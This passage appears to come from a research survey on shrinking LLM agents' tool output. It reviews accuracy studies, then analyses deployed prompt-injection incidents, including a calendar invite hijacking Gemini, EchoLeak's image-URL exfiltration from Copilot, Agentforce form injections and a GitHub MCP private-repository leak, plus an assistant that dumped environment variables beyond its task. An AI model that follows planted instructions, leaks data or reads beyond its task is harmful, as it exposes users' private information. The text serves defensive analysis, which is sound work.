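Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), a team led by IBM researchers, directly tested the effect of the length of tool output in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* They asked 15 models 1,298 questions about real tool results in JSON, a text format made of named and nested fields. The results came from services such as hotel booking, flight seat maps and company filings. Depending on the question, the models had to find a single value, list every record that met a condition, or do a calculation across records.

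The researchers merged records into tool results of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. As the results grew, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral Large. At 80,000 tokens, they also varied the position of the record containing the answer, and models did better when it was near the end. Position changed accuracy by 5% for GPT-4o and 75% for Mistral Large, so a weak model's accuracy may depend on how the tool sorts its records.

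All 15 models are now old, and the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large shows that one model's accuracy loss is a poor predictor of another's. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found smaller effects, in both directions, after removing lines from tool results on Oolong, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from a long text. With 30% fewer tokens, MiMo-V2-Flash improved from 92.4% to 94.6%, or about six more correct answers on 280 questions. With 14% fewer tokens, Qwen3-Coder-Next fell from 81.7% to 80.3%, or about four fewer correct answers.

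Long tool results are also correlated with failure on whole tasks. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran agents on 108 tasks involving 32 applications, such as email, spreadsheets and online shops. Between about 15% and 35% of runs, depending on the model, included an overlong tool result. Most models succeeded less often in those runs, even though many of the tasks were logically simple, such as comparing prices. The long results may not have caused the failures, because an agent that lists an entire database may already have misunderstood the task.

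### Keeping only the fields a question needs

Kate and colleagues also tested a near-ideal form of output minimization. They used code they had written to compute the correct answer to each question to choose which parts of the JSON to keep. The average result shrank from 60,968 characters to 5,056, and accuracy rose by 8 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. This is strong evidence that surplus output causes ordinary mistakes.

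The researchers' review of 50 failures suggests that returning less output helps because a model can't pick the wrong field or record if the tool never returns it. For example, a model that was asked for the area of one hotel room gave the area of another. The hotel results also had three fields with similar meanings, `name`, `room_name` and `name_without_policy`.

But no real tool has code that already computes the right answer, so these gains are an upper limit. In *Squeez*, Kovács (2026) measured how well a realistic selector can do by training a small model to take a question and one tool result from a coding task and return only the relevant lines. In one example, only two lines of a 250-line status report mattered. They showed that a program had stopped because it ran out of memory, and gave its exit code.

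On 618 test examples, the trained model removed 92% of the text and kept 86% of the needed lines. An untrained model about 18 times larger kept 75% of the needed lines, and a keyword search that returned a tenth of the lines kept 22%. When nothing was relevant, the trained model returned nothing in 80% of cases, compared with 7% for the larger model.

Kovács did not test whether agents then complete more tasks. Losing one needed line in seven might do no harm if another line contains the same information, or it might remove the only clue to a bug.

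### Writing code to process a result

A model can also write a program to process a result, as CaMeL's planner does. Kate and colleagues compared this with asking the model for the answer directly. Writing code was more accurate overall for 13 of the 15 models, and for all 15 on questions that required filtering or calculation. For single values, 10 models did better when they answered directly.

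The researchers then varied how much of the result the model saw while writing the code. In every case, the model received a schema, which lists the fields and their types.

1. Accuracy was highest when the model saw the whole result.
2. It was lower with a condensed version, which kept only one item from each list.
3. It was lowest when the model saw none of the result.

The schema left out details that the code needed. For example, it listed a price as text but didn't show that every price began with "USD", so code that treated the price as a plain number would fail. One example price would show the prefix, but a single example can't show how values vary between records.

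This result differs from that of the ideal test, in which shorter tool results improved both direct answers and code, because the researchers chose what to remove differently. In the ideal test they knew what each question needed, whereas here they applied the same condensing rule to every question.

A planner that never reads tool results is in the third position, which may explain why such planners fail some tasks. A tool's developer could put invented sample values in the tool's description to show the planner the format without exposing real data, though Kate and colleagues didn't test this.

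### Leaving a long report in a file

Many agent applications save long tool results to files. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects accuracy, using PHREEQC, a water chemistry simulator whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters.

Agents had to set up and run simulations to answer 158 multiple-choice questions. For most questions, the wrong options differed from the right one only in the last digit. In one condition, the agent received the whole report in its context, with the middle cut out if the report exceeded 100,000 characters. In the other, the agent received an index of the report's sections and could open any lines.

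| Model | Change in accuracy with the index (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −11.3 | −18.0 to −4.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7.9 | −14.9 to −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.2 | −5.5 to +5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.5 | −3.8 to +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.6 | −3.8 to +2.5 |

In these runs, an agent might also have written a different simulation in each condition. To rule this out for GPT-5.2, Zhang and colleagues stopped its earlier runs just after the first successful simulation, then continued each one twice, once with the full report and once with the index. Accuracy was 71.2% with the full report and 61.8% with the index, a loss of 9.4 points that differences between simulations can't explain. They didn't repeat this test with GPT-5.1, so such differences may account for some of its 11.3-point loss.

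#### Two copies of one pH value

One question asked for the pH of pure water after the first addition of sulfuric acid. The options were 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745. GPT-5.1's simulation wrote the result to two files. The standard report gave the pH as 2.751, and a second file, which the agent had requested in its simulation code, gave 2.75065.

GPT-5.1 chose the correct answer, 2.751, when it had the full report in its context. When it had the index instead, it opened only its own file, dropped the last two digits and chose 2.750, although the index listed the section of the report that contained the correct value.

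With the index, the three GPT models left the report unopened in 42% to 60% of runs, compared with about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The GPT models also often cut digits off instead of rounding. When cutting digits gave a wrong option and rounding gave the right one, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option in 26 of 35 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1 of 35.

#### Build, exposure and closure

PHREEQC gives the same output whenever it runs the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations and find where each answer went wrong. They divided the work into three stages:

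- **Build:** Did any of the agent's simulations produce the correct value?
- **Exposure:** If so, did the agent see that value?
- **Closure:** If it saw the value, did it choose the matching option?

If $p$, $s$ and $c$ are the success rates of the three stages, and $u$ is the share of questions the agent got right without seeing the correct value, then:

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,s\,c + u$$

The table includes a third condition, in which the agent received the index and an instruction to take its answer from the report. The stage rates cover only the 137 questions with numerical answers.

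| Model | What the agent received | Accuracy | Report unopened | Build | Exposure | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Full report | 65.8% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Index | 55.5% | 53.0% | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | Index and instruction | 61.7% | 1.6% | 50.7% | 92.1% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Full report | 67.7% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Index | 58.0% | 60.3% | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
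| GPT-5.2 | Index and instruction | 66.8% | 0.0% | 63.1% | 95.4% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Full report | 76.6% | 0.0% | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Index | 73.4% | 41.8% | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Index and instruction | 81.6% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 96.7% | 99.0% |

For GPT-5.2, the product $p\,s\,c$ falls from about 60% with the full report to 47% with the index, although the build rate hardly changes. The agent computed the right value about as often but used it less often. The pH example is a closure failure because an agent that saw 2.75065 is counted as having seen the correct value. In most exposure failures, the agent skipped the report and used a different quantity from its own file.

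GPT-5.4 made the same mistakes, but it also built more correct simulations with the index. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the problem would not have been visible from its overall accuracy alone.

GPT-5.1 also lost some accuracy because, with the index, it more often declined to answer on the grounds that no option matched its result. With the full report, it tended to pick the nearest option, which was right about a third of the time.

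#### Telling the agent which file to use

When instructed to use the report, the models almost always opened it, and closure rose to about 99%. GPT-5.2 returned to roughly the accuracy it had with the full report, while GPT-5.1 remained about 5 points short. GPT-5.4 scored about 8 points above its average with the full report, so a short result with clear directions can produce higher accuracy than a long one.

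An instruction to round correctly, which named no file, didn't help. GPT-5.2 still chose the wrong option in 17 of the 25 cases where cutting digits led to it. Another repair worked. The application put reports of up to 100,000 characters into the context and used the index only for longer ones. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, this was about as accurate as naming the report, and with it the developer doesn't need to know which file an agent should trust.

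The 9.4-point loss depended on a second copy of the value and on answer options that made a wrong last digit count as an error, so it isn't a general estimate of the accuracy lost by keeping results in files. When Zhang and colleagues removed the options, GPT-5.4 still ignored the report on 97 of 145 questions, but the grading accepted extra digits, so this test doesn't show that ignoring the report lowers accuracy. With the index, the GPT models read only 6% to 13% fewer tokens per question than with the full report.

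### Dropping old results

Coding agents accumulate a lot of old tool output. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to reduce it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. One agent kept its full history. Another masked old tool results, replacing those from before the last ten turns with a short placeholder but keeping the agent's reasoning and tool calls. A third used a model to summarize older turns.

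| Model | Solved, full history | Solved, masked | Solved, summarized | Cost per task, full history | Cost per task, masked | Cost per task, summarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51 | $0.46 | $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29 | $0.61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
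| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56 | $0.24 | $0.25 |

Masking roughly halved the cost in four of the five set-ups and usually made little difference to the number of problems solved. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning was the exception, losing 4 points with masking and 9 with summaries. Both losses are statistically significant, so the paper's general conclusion that these methods save money without significantly reducing performance is too strong.

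Summaries did no better overall than masking, even though they keep main facts that masking removes. They also lengthened some runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning took 52 turns on average with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries leave out signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop.

How long to keep tool results depends on the agent's software. A ten-turn window worked well in SWE-agent, the program used for the main tests, but sharply reduced performance in OpenHands. Lengthening the window to 58 turns fixed this. OpenHands keeps failed attempts in the history, and these probably use up much of a short window.

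Masking gives little protection against prompt injection, because the agent reads each result in full before it is masked. It does limit how long private details stay in the context.

### Pruning results for the current task

Pruning removes the parts of a result that seem irrelevant to what the agent is doing, whereas masking removes results by age, whether or not the agent still needs them. In *SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the agent can add a question, such as "How is authentication handled?", to any command that reads files. A small model then scores each line against the question, and the agent receives only the lines that score well.

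With Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-Pruner reduced token use by 23% on SWE-bench Verified, and the agent solved 360 of the 500 problems instead of 353. With GLM-4.6, it reduced token use by 38%, and the agent solved 283 instead of 277. Gains of six or seven problems could be chance, but there is no sign in these results that pruning lowered accuracy.

Other ways of shortening the same material did worse. On a sample of 50 problems, the unpruned agent solved 62%.

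| Method | Solved | Token use, compared with no pruning |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Pruner | 64% | −31% |
| Summary written by a model | 56% | −18% |
| Removing individual words or tokens (LLMLingua-2) | 54% | −12% |
| Compression based on code structure (LongCodeZip) | 54% | −9% |
| Retrieving similar passages | 50% | −21% |

Each problem is worth 2 points here, so SWE-Pruner solved only one more problem than the unpruned agent, while the other methods solved three to six fewer. Wang, Shi and colleagues think that deleting individual tokens breaks the code's syntax and that retrieving whole passages misses small details.

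#### Pruning with a stronger model

The savings were smaller with a stronger agent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Context Pruning for Coding Agents via Multi-Rubric Latent Reasoning* and compared SWE-Pruner with their own pruner, LaMR.

| Agent | Pruner | Solved | Turns | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 70.6% | 51.0 | 0.911 |
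| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-Pruner | 72.0% | 41.7 | 0.701 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | LaMR | 71.8% | 39.6 | 0.633 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 75.6% | 30.9 | 0.467 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-Pruner | 76.6% | 26.8 | 0.498 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | LaMR | 76.0% | 25.8 | 0.453 |

SWE-Pruner increased token use by 6.6% with Opus 4.6. The researchers say this is because it removes lines that look irrelevant but that other code needs, such as import statements, so the agent has to read files again. LaMR keeps more of these lines by scoring them separately and restoring some with ordinary code.

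Their explanation doesn't fit this table very well, because the agent took fewer turns with SWE-Pruner than without it. It fits the results better on SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about code. There, Opus 4.6 took more turns with SWE-Pruner in all three repositories, and its token use rose by between 1% and 22%. Without pruning, Opus 4.6 also used about half as many tokens as Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, so SWE-Pruner had fewer tokens to save.

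#### Using the agent's own judgment of relevance

SWE-Pruner Pro, the later system used in the Oolong test, doesn't need a question from the agent. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained a small classifier that uses the agent model's internal activations to predict which lines matter. On SWE-QA-Pro, a related set of code questions, the system reduced Qwen3-Coder-Next's token use by 39%, and the average score rose from 7.60 to 7.84 out of 10.

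When the researchers instead prompted Qwen3-Coder-Next directly to choose which lines to keep, its score on the same benchmark fell to 6.96. The model's activations apparently contain better information about relevance than its stated choices do.

Poor pruning can also use more tokens than it saves. On Oolong, LLMLingua-2 nearly tripled MiMo-V2-Flash's token use and lowered its accuracy from 92.4% to 87.1%. Wang, Shi and colleagues point out that wrongly removing a few lines is disastrous in a five-line result but hardly matters in one of 300 lines. Pruning a short result also saves little, so a simple rule would be to leave short results unpruned.

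SWE-Pruner Pro shortens each result for later turns, after the agent has read it in full. Like masking, this can reduce clutter but can't keep an injected instruction away from the model. SWE-Pruner and LaMR remove text before the agent sees it, but neither paper tests its method against attacks.

### Whether the agent asks for more

Cutting tool output does less harm if the agent can recover what is missing. Many tools therefore return the first part of a long result and let the agent request the next. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examined logs from coding agents and found that they never requested another part after a shortened result, but went straight on to their next step. The paper concludes that a tool should rank its items so that the first part includes the one the agent is most likely to need.

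Agents do sometimes look for the output that was left out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened the PHREEQC report in about 90% of runs when it had only the index, and Opus 4.6 took extra turns on pruned code, which suggests that it was looking for missing pieces. The difference may be that an index or broken code makes a gap obvious, while a list of ten search results looks complete. If so, a tool that shortens its output should indicate what it left out, but none of these experiments tested this.

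An agent also needs to know what to ask for. To email Dana, it can ask for her address, but when it searches unfamiliar code for the cause of a bug, it may not know which line matters until it sees it. SWE-Pruner returns the full output whenever the agent leaves the question out of its tool call, so the agent can explore first and narrow its reading later.

Other 2026 experiments on leaving material in files had mixed results. According to Zhang and colleagues' review, Sen and colleagues found that putting search results in files lowered accuracy in nine of ten combinations of model and agent software. McMillan found that putting a database's schema in files slightly helped the strongest models but hurt open-weight ones. Cao and colleagues found that files help when the material is far too large for the context. For accuracy alone, it therefore seems best to show the agent any tool output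 that fits comfortably in its context and put the rest in files, but showing short outputs gives up the protection that hiding them can offer against injected instructions and leaks.

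## Incidents and practice in deployed agents

Security researchers have repeatedly made deployed assistants leak private data by planting text where the assistant would read it. Returning less tool output would probably have stopped some of these attacks, but it would have made no difference to others because the planted text was in the part of the result that the task needed. Developers advise returning less mainly to save tokens and improve accuracy. To defend against injections, they rely more on training models to resist them, running detectors and limiting what an agent can do.

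### Five leaks

| Incident | What the agent read | What the task needed | Likely effect of returning less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Google Calendar, January 2026 | Every field of the user's calendar events | Start and end times | Stops the attack |
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2026 | A customer record containing text from a public web form | Varies with the task | Stops the attack if the task doesn't need the free text |
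| Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025 | Passages from emails, files and chats | The passages that answer the user's question | Leaves less to steal |
| GitHub, May 2025 | The text of public bug reports, then private code repositories | The text of the bug reports | None |
| A coding assistant, November 2026 (no attacker) | All the variables set on a computer | Probably a few settings | Prevents the exposure |

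The last column is a judgment based on the published accounts, since nobody seems to have rerun these attacks with smaller tool results. The incidents also lack a comparison group. Researchers publish attacks that work, and nobody counts the attempts that failed because a tool returned too little to exploit. Most findings come from security companies, which have a commercial reason to stress the danger.

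### A calendar question that needed only times

The best example in favor of returning fewer fields is an attack that the security firm Miggo discovered on Google's assistant, Gemini. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, the assistant read all the data in a user's calendar events, including titles, times, attendees and descriptions. An attacker could therefore send the user an invitation with instructions in its description.

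The attack took effect only when the user asked about their schedule. Android Authority gives the example "Am I free on Saturday?" Gemini then summarised the user's meetings for a particular day, wrote the summary into a new calendar event that the attacker could read, and told the user that the slot was free.

Gemini needed only the start and end times of Saturday's events to answer that question. If ordinary code had extracted those times and given Gemini nothing else, the attacker would have had nowhere to put an instruction, though they could still have sent an invitation that made the user look busy.

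Google already used a separate, isolated model to detect malicious prompts, but Dataconomy (2026) reports that the attack got past it. According to Miggo, this happened because the instructions looked like a request any user might make. Leaving the description out of the tool output would have stopped the attack however the instructions were worded.

Other calendar questions need more data. To say what Saturday's meeting is about, an assistant needs the title and perhaps the description, and the organiser writes both. A calendar tool would therefore need several output formats. The agent should choose one before it reads any events, so that an invitation can't influence the choice. Google has since fixed the vulnerability.

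### A customer record and a public form

Many Salesforce customers have a website form that writes visitors' details straight into their customer database. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports the security firm Zenity's account of how an attacker could use that form against Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product. The attacker submitted a form containing hidden instructions. When an agent later processed the record, it looked up other customers' company names and deal sizes and sent them out through domain-name lookups, which Salesforce's link filter didn't catch.

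Whether fewer fields would have helped depends on the agent's job. An agent that assigns new enquiries to salespeople by region needs only the region, which the form could offer as a fixed list, but one that summarises what each visitor wants has to read the visitor's own words. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that in an earlier attack on the same product, the instructions were in the form's long free-text description field.

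Zenity also points out that the injection could have made the agent request anything its query tool could reach. A limit on which fields the tool returns holds after a hijacking only if the developer sets it, because an agent that chooses the fields in each call can be made to request more.

Salesforce fixed both vulnerabilities by blocking the routes through which data could leave. In 2025 it enforced a list of trusted web addresses and secured an expired domain that attackers could have used, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports. The 2026 attack bypassed the address control, and Salesforce closed that gap in August. In between, the firm Capsule Security found another leak through public forms, which affected both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). Attackers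 can keep looking for other ways to extract data as long as agents read the forms.

### EchoLeak and its successors

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the account of the team that found it. The attacker only had to send an employee an email, and the employee didn't need to open it.

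When the employee asked Copilot a question, Copilot searched their mailbox, files and Teams chats and put matching passages in its context. If those passages included the attacker's email, the instructions in it made Copilot take the most sensitive information in the context and put it into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then requested the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

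Several safeguards failed. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email because the instructions in it seemed to be written for a human reader. Copilot's link filter missed links written in a less common way. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but one of those sites would forward the request to the attacker's server.

Copilot's search already minimized output by returning only passages that seemed relevant. The attackers exploited this by dividing a long email into sections on common workplace topics, so that many different questions would match at least one section. When a system selects passages by their text, an attacker can write text that looks relevant.

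Selecting by source would have been safer. Answering a question about the company's leave policy doesn't require email from outside the company, so code could have excluded that email. This wouldn't protect an employee who asks about a customer's latest message.

Smaller results would also have left less data to steal. Ravia says the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and retrieved files. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, says the email made Copilot access internal files, which sounds broader than leaking data already in the context. On Ravia's account, removing irrelevant passages would have protected their contents, but the passage that answered the question would have remained, and it might have been confidential.

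Ravia calls the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation", meaning that an outsider's email makes the model use data the outsider has no right to see. A permitted-flow policy like the one in FIDES would block the image, because the context holds internal data and the attacker's server isn't a permitted reader. This works only if the application treats displaying an image as an action that sends data.

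Willison (2025) notes that the team reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft had fixed it by June. Microsoft found no affected customers. In December 2026, the same research group published three more attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes them as "zero-click" chains. Each began with an email that Copilot retrieved during an ordinary request. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists three ways the data got out: an image address, a link to a saved file, and code.

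Microsoft patched the flaws between September and November, and the researchers know of no real attacks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that "too little progress has been made". They work for a company that sells AI security, but the three new routes support their view.

### A bug report that the agent had to read

Cutting fields from tool output would have made no difference to an attack on agents that use GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a developer with one public code repository and several private ones. Anyone can file a bug report (an "issue") in the public repository.

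In the demonstration, the developer asked an agent to look at the open issues, one of which contained instructions from an attacker. The agent followed those instructions, read the private repositories and published what it found in a proposed change to the public repository. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the developer's salary and their plan to move to South America.

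The task required the text of the issues, which contained the attacker's instructions. A tool that first returned only issue titles would have delayed the attack until the agent opened the issue. After reading the instructions, the agent fetched the private data in separate calls that the user's task didn't require. Trimming the results of those calls wouldn't have helped much either, because the hijacked agent decided what to look for.

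Invariant Labs recommends limiting the agent to one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the leak no matter how the attacker worded the issue. The company says the agent keeps its full functionality within authorised boundaries, but the rule also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories. An attacker could still make the agent change the public repository.

The demonstration used Claude 4 Opus, which was then one of Anthropic's newest models and is now old. Invariant Labs says many off-the-shelf injection detectors also missed the attack.

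According to GitHub (2025), its server later began scanning tool calls involving public repositories, in both directions, for secrets such as access tokens. This can keep credentials out of both the agent's context and public posts. The scanning probably wouldn't have caught the developer's salary or travel plans, which don't have a recognisable format.

### A leak without an attacker

An agent can also take in too much data on its own. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant instead read all the computer's environment variables, which exposed live passwords. It had also repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions.

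A tool that returned the names of the variables but not their values would have let the assistant see which settings existed and then request the value of one that wasn't secret. Udinmwen reports that agents ignore past warnings, so a limit built into the tool should be more reliable than a correction in an earlier session. But the limit works only if the agent has no other way to print the values, such as an unrestricted command line.

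### What Anthropic recommends

Anthropic advises developers in its *Define tools* documentation to return only the fields that Claude needs "to reason about its next step". It gives two reasons, neither related to security: long results waste context and make it harder for Claude to find what matters.

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* advises against a tool that returns every contact in an address book, and suggests one that searches for a contact or one that sends a contact a message. The messaging tool could be very good for security, although Anthropic recommends it for other reasons. The agent would supply Dana's name and the agenda, and ordinary code would look up her address and send the email, so none of her record would need to enter the context.

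Anthropic also suggests replacing three tools that fetch a customer's details, transactions and notes with a single tool that compiles all the recent, relevant information. This reduces the number of calls but can return more than the agent needs. An agent that needs one transaction, for example, might also receive notes that somebody else wrote.

#### Concise and detailed results

Anthropic also suggests letting the agent choose between a concise and a detailed format. In its example, a detailed result for a Slack conversation takes 206 tokens and a concise one takes 72, about 65% fewer. The concise version keeps the text of the conversation and leaves out the message, channel and user identifiers.

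The concise format is a sensible way to save tokens, but it does almost nothing against injection. It keeps the messages, where an attacker would write instructions, and removes identifiers that are mostly harmless and that the agent needs to fetch the replies. The agent also controls the setting, so a hijacked agent could request the detailed version.

The same applies to length limits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, limits tool results to 25,000 tokens by default. A malicious instruction may need only a sentence, so it can easily fit within that limit.

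Anthropic's two documents give slightly different advice about what is useful for a tool to return. The documentation includes UUIDs (long standard identifiers), while the engineering article advises leaving them out. The article reports that replacing such identifiers with meaningful names made Claude more precise in retrieval tasks. It also reports better results on held-out tasks after Claude helped revise the company's Slack and Asana tools, but those revisions included other changes besides shortening results, so the effect of shortening alone is unknown. The article reports no tests against injections, and Anthropic chose which of its internal results to publish.

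### Code execution and output schemas

An agent can save more tokens by writing a program that calls the tools. The results go to the program, and the model receives only what the program prints. To find Dana's address among 500 contacts, the program could search every record and print only that address. Anthropic's optional `allowed_callers` setting lets a developer make a tool available to code.

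Returning less tool output can keep a malicious comment out of the context, but ordinary code execution doesn't guarantee this. The model may print a whole record to see how the data looks, which is sensible because models write more accurate code when they have seen the data. Without CaMeL's restrictions, a model that has read one hostile message can write a program that follows the attacker's instructions.

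The environment where the code runs also needs protection. AIAIAI.FYI reports that one of the 2026 attacks on Copilot used code to send data out, even though Microsoft had documented a block on outgoing traffic from that environment.

MCP lets a tool declare an output schema, which lists the fields in its results and their types. An application can use the schema to pick out fields with ordinary code before the model reads anything, and a planner that never sees results can use it to write correct programs. However, the schema doesn't specify which fields a task needs, and a comment field defined as text can contain an attack and still conform to the schema.

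None of these measures is a dual-LLM design. Google's isolated model comes closest among the products above, but it is used to detect malicious prompts, and Gemini's main model still read the calendar descriptions after the check.

### Leaving tool results whole

The main alternative is to let the agent read everything, train the model to resist planted instructions, and restrict actions that could do serious harm or require confirmation for them. The agent then sees the comment that Dana is on leave, and nobody has to predict which fields it will need. This approach also offers some protection when the hostile text is in the part of the result that the agent needs for its task, as in the GitHub attack.

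Letting agents see full tool output has become more attractive as models have become better at resisting prompt injection. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5.1, attackers with 15 tries each succeeded in 1.0% of cases, and AgentDojo's fixed attacks no longer work on an undefended GPT-5.5. For a low-risk agent on such a resistant model, hiding every tool result might do more harm than good, because the agent would complete fewer tasks.

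The remaining risk matters for an agent with access to valuable data. If attacks succeed within 15 tries in 1% of cases, an attacker who targets 200 agents might hijack about two of them, assuming those agents resemble the benchmark. In Anthropic's coding tests, the automated attacker succeeded more than half the time, always through the older model that takes over some requests. An application can therefore be more vulnerable than the model its developer advertises.

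OpenAI's 3.77% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol is a share of attacks, so it doesn't measure how often a persistent attacker would eventually succeed. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose the tests and decided what to publish, though Anthropic, to its credit, published the unfavourable coding result. The two companies' rates can't be compared because the attacks and the number of tries differed.

#### Limiting what an agent can do

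Limits on an agent's actions don't depend on the model noticing an attack. Willison argues that prompt injection can leak private data only if the agent has access to that data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the leak, so a developer can remove whichever the task needs least.

For the calendar question, the malicious text was the easiest thing to remove. The GitHub agent had to read outsiders' text, but it didn't need access to the private repositories. Copilot often needs both internal files and outside email, so the only remaining option is to block the ways data can leave. The repeated attacks on Copilot and Agentforce show how difficult it is to block all of them, especially when a product displays links and images or runs code.

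Limits on sending data don't prevent other harms. An agent that can't contact an outside server can still delete a file or give the user false information from a planted message.

#### Asking the user

Users who review each tool call can catch some of what these limits miss. Claude Desktop, the application in the GitHub demonstration, asks for approval of each call by default, so a careful user would have had several chances to notice the agent opening private repositories. But DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow".

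Confirmation also works only for steps that the application treats as actions. In the EchoLeak attack, the data left when a browser loaded an image, so there was no tool call to approve. In the calendar attack, the harmful step was creating an event, which assistants do routinely. For a user to spot the harm, the approval request would have had to show the event's description and who could read it.

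Hiding tool results can make user confirmation more useful, because an agent such as Prudentia needs approval far less often than one that reads everything and asks before each consequential action.
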